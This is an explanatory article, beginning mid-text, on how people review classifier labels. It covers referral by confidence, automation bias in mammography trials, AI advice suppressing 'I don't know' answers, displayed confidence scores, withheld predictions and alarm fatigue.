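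None of these investigations measured the accuracy gap, which would require running the same classifier again on the complete input. Uber's replay came closest, but it used different software. Hospitals have complete records, but the later entries include doctors' orders, so a sepsis program's later predictions may improve only because they reflect a doctor's judgment. An auditor could remove those orders and run the program again to see how much its accuracy improves as the patient's own measurements accumulate.

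## Experiments on people who receive the labels

Organizations that use classifiers for serious decisions usually have a person check at least some of the labels. A reviewer can use evidence the classifier didn't have, and may not make the same mistakes. But if the classifier reports high confidence in a wrong label, the case may never reach the reviewer. A reviewer who does see the case has to judge it independently instead of repeating the label. Any correction must also reach whoever acts on the label, which didn't happen in Baltimore County.

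### When referral reduces errors

Selective prediction lets a classifier handle some cases and leave the rest to people. For example, if a classifier would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong on its own, a hospital might refer the 200 cases with the lowest confidence scores to its doctors.

| Classifier's errors among the 200 referred | Doctors' accuracy on those 200 | Classifier's errors among the other 800 | Doctors' errors | Total errors |
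|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 20 | 90% | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 60 | 70% | 40 | 60 | 100 |

In the first row, referral reduces the errors from 100 to 60. In the second, the total stays at 100 even though the doctors examine 200 cases. Choosing 200 cases at random would also catch about 20 of the errors, so this classifier's confidence is useless for deciding which cases to refer. In the third row, the classifier's confidence is as informative as in the first, but the doctors also struggle with the referred cases, as they might if the X-rays are blurred.

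An engineer can use a risk-coverage curve to estimate the errors among the other 800 cases. Estimating the doctors' errors requires an experiment with doctors, because they may behave differently when they know a classifier has already examined the case.

Trials suggest that people and classifiers can share the work of cancer screening. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites large trials in which AI reduced radiologists' workload by up to 44% without a meaningful loss in detection. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women, one radiologist and a program together found 4% more breast cancers than two radiologists did. The program halved the number of independent readings by radiologists. But *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening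 cohort* notes that 38% more cases went to arbitration, so resolving disagreements offset some of the saved work.

A classifier's high accuracy on the cases it keeps can be less impressive than it sounds. A September report in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a program that classified 68% of three-dimensional mammograms as low risk. Of these labels, 99.8% were right, compared with 99.9% of radiologists' negative readings. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted in a July article in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), puts the base rate of breast cancer in North American screening at about 0.4%. At that rate, labeling every mammogram negative without looking at it would be right about 99.6% of the time. Per 1,000 negative labels, this approach would miss about four cancers, the program about two and a radiologist about one.

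### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

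| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare ratings made with wrong suggestions to ratings made with right ones, rather than to unaided ratings, so part of the gap may reflect help from the right suggestions. The product was fictitious, and its 30% error rate in the main part of the test was chosen for the experiment.

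Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a commercial program on 10 readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without help. Six weeks later they examined the same ones with the program, which marked suspicious regions and gave each a score of up to 100. The program missed 14 cancers in the set. The median reader caught 71% of these without the program and 39% with it.

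With the program, readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had wrongly marked, up from 21% without it. Deference to the program could explain the missed cancers, but not why readers rejected more of its false marks. They may instead have become less willing to call women back in the second round. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the study can't separate the effect of the program from the effect of the order.

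Eye-tracking offers some support for automation bias. On the cancers the program had missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the program and 0.47 without it. The lower rate fits a less thorough search, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain such a large loss of accuracy by itself.

People can also defer to a wrong human opinion. In the double-reading study, a second reader examined each mammogram after either a radiologist or a program had given a first opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the program rather than a radiologist. Final accuracy was still lower with the program (80.8%) than with a radiologist (85.0%), because the program raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

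A program can improve readers' overall accuracy despite automation bias. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI support improved radiologists' accuracy in detecting breast cancer. Suppose readers working alone find 80 of 100 cancers, and with a program they find 90% of those it marks but only 40% of those it misses. If the program marks 90 cancers, the readers find 85 in total. If it marks only 70, they find 75, fewer than they would find alone.

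### A ready answer replaces "I don't know"

Reviewers can also decline to judge and pass a case to somebody else. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to an AI answer makes people less willing to decline. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could ask a language model for advice.

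In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. Another experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the groups that were not paid for accuracy, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two shares.

| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
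| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Answered wrongly | 55% | 89% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 |

Without AI, participants' average confidence was close to their share of correct answers, but with AI it was 66 points too high.

Across all unpaid conditions, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong, so the drop doesn't measure how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use. They argue that relying on such bad advice can't count as sensible delegation. But participants had no obvious way to know how bad it was, and someone who usually gets good answers from a chatbot has some reason to trust the next one.

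Money made people somewhat more careful. In the experiment with confidence ratings, other groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Over the six questions, participants without AI lost about 8 cents on average, while those with AI lost about 38 cents. In a later experiment, where people were reminded of the payments before every question, they declined 41% of the questions without AI and 8% with it. Displaying the AI's advice automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

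The paper had not been peer reviewed when IBM reported on it. Film trivia also differs greatly from medicine, although radiology trainees sometimes gain confidence in a similar way. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainees kept their rating after seeing a program's output but changed their confidence in it. Their main reason was that they trusted the program more than their own first judgement.

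### Showing the confidence

If reviewers can see the classifier's confidence, they can spend more effort on doubtful labels. In an article from RSNA, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias, but his experiment didn't test this.

A case from the study by Taib and colleagues suggests that scores may help. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the program marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked a suspicious region when working alone, and two did with the program. The low scores may have reassured them, but this is one case, and no reader saw the marks without the scores.

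*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions less accurate, even though the predictions came with scores. In the experiment, 259 clinicians chose treatments for simulated patients, based on real cases, who had severe breathing trouble. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. A program scored each disease from 0 to 100 on a bar that ran from "unlikely" to "likely". When its predictions were wrong, 50% of the clinicians' treatment decisions were correct, compared with 62% without AI. Every clinician who received a prediction also saw its score, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the scores would have made the decisions better or worse.

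The researchers had adjusted these scores so that 50 separated a positive label from a negative one for all three diseases. Like Epic's sepsis scores, they were not probabilities. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, wants trainees to learn the difference between such scores and probabilities.

Even a proper probability can mislead reviewers if the classifier is overconfident. People might learn to discount these probabilities if they regularly find out which labels were wrong. Jabbour and colleagues cite earlier work in which people adjusted their trust in AI through experience, but doctors often don't learn whether a diagnosis was right.

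### Judging before seeing the label

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own opinion before opening the program's output, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on its answer. His own experiment provides little evidence that the order matters.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the program's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw a wrong rating before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings, or 36.1%. When they decided first, they changed their correct rating to match the program's wrong one in 61 of 180, or 33.9%.

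In an experiment on financial decisions, people also readily abandoned choices they had already recorded. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had participants choose an option, then showed them AI advice to choose a different one. Participants who always received advice and did not consider themselves experts switched to the recommended option in 73% of decisions. The advice was always sound, so these changes weren't errors.

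Recording the first judgement may still be useful if the reviewer can't change it alone. A hospital could send every disagreement between the reviewer and the program to a third person, which would catch some wrong revisions but take extra work.

Adding a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the program's output had a larger effect in Pesapane's experiment. Radiologists then followed wrong ratings about half as often, in 17.8% of readings if they saw the rating first and 17.2% if they saw it afterwards. But the heatmap session came last, so practice may have contributed. If the heatmaps still reflected the program's original output, they may also have conflicted with the altered ratings and made them easier to notice. In a genuine error, however, the heatmap and the rating would come from the same mistaken calculation. Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

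### Withholding doubtful labels

The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues also tested selective prediction. For some clinicians, the program hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. It still showed its predictions for the patient's other possible diseases.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
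| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Overall accuracy recovered only partly, though the remaining gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. For patients with severe breathing trouble, a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unnecessary one.

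The referral calculation assumes that doctors judge a referred case as they would if no classifier existed. These clinicians apparently did not, even though they had confirmed that a withheld prediction could mean that the program did or did not suspect the disease. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the disease was absent. The predictions still on the screen may also have made the other diseases seem more likely.

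Clinicians who had used decision-support software before recovered all of their lost accuracy when the program withheld its wrong predictions. Training might therefore help, but this group also had more physicians and more older clinicians, and the study was too small for a formal comparison. Jabbour and colleagues cite a 2022 conservation study by Bondi and colleagues in which withholding labels did reduce the harm from wrong ones. In that study the program showed either its whole output or none of it, so when it withheld a label, no other predictions remained to distract people.

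Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A program in use has to rely on something like its own confidence, so it would still show its most confident errors. The 55% figure may therefore be optimistic for an overconfident classifier.

Withholding some labels can also change how people respond to the rest. Wolczynski and colleagues told one group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, though it withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone then received advice on two final decisions. Among the 115 participants who rated their financial skill highest, the acceptance rate was 53.3% in the first group and 38.2% in a group that had always received advice. Among the other participants, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

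Self-rated experts' trust rose even though the AI's advice was equally sound in both groups. Their higher acceptance helps if they would otherwise ignore sound advice. But if an overconfident classifier withheld its doubtful labels, experts might also become more willing to accept the confident errors it still showed them.

### When most alarms are false

Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect to automation bias. Staff who see mostly false alarms may respond more slowly or stop checking carefully, and can then miss real ones, an effect called alarm fatigue. In the Boston hospitals, hourly checks produced 24 false sepsis alarms for every correct one, so a nurse who ignored every alarm would have been right 96% of the time. Wolfe describes a related effect in visual searches, where people miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer.

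Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which large numbers of alerts from clinical software made people substantially less likely to accept them. In their own experiment, self-rated experts who received advice on every decision accepted less of it as the tasks went on, even though the advice was always sound. Evaluating so many recommendations may therefore tire people even when there are no false alarms.

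ScreenTrustCAD measured how radiologists responded to a program's flags in routine screening. According to DOTmed, they called back 4.6% of the women flagged only by the program, 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist, and 57.2% of those flagged by both radiologists. DOTmed reports that the radiologists discounted the program's flags even though it identified cancer at a higher rate. However, the trial didn't vary the number of false alarms, so it can't show that fatigue was the reason. The radiologists may have trusted a colleague more from the start, or seen nothing suspicious in the areas the program marked.

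Alarms also take time to check. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the median reading took 25 seconds when the program marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more regions. Over 100 mammograms, an extra 9 seconds each would add 15 minutes.

Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks, and that they do so without increasing the number of marks. These aims conflict for any one classifier, because raising the threshold to produce fewer marks would also leave more cancers unmarked. Readers missed unmarked cancers more often with the program's help than without it.
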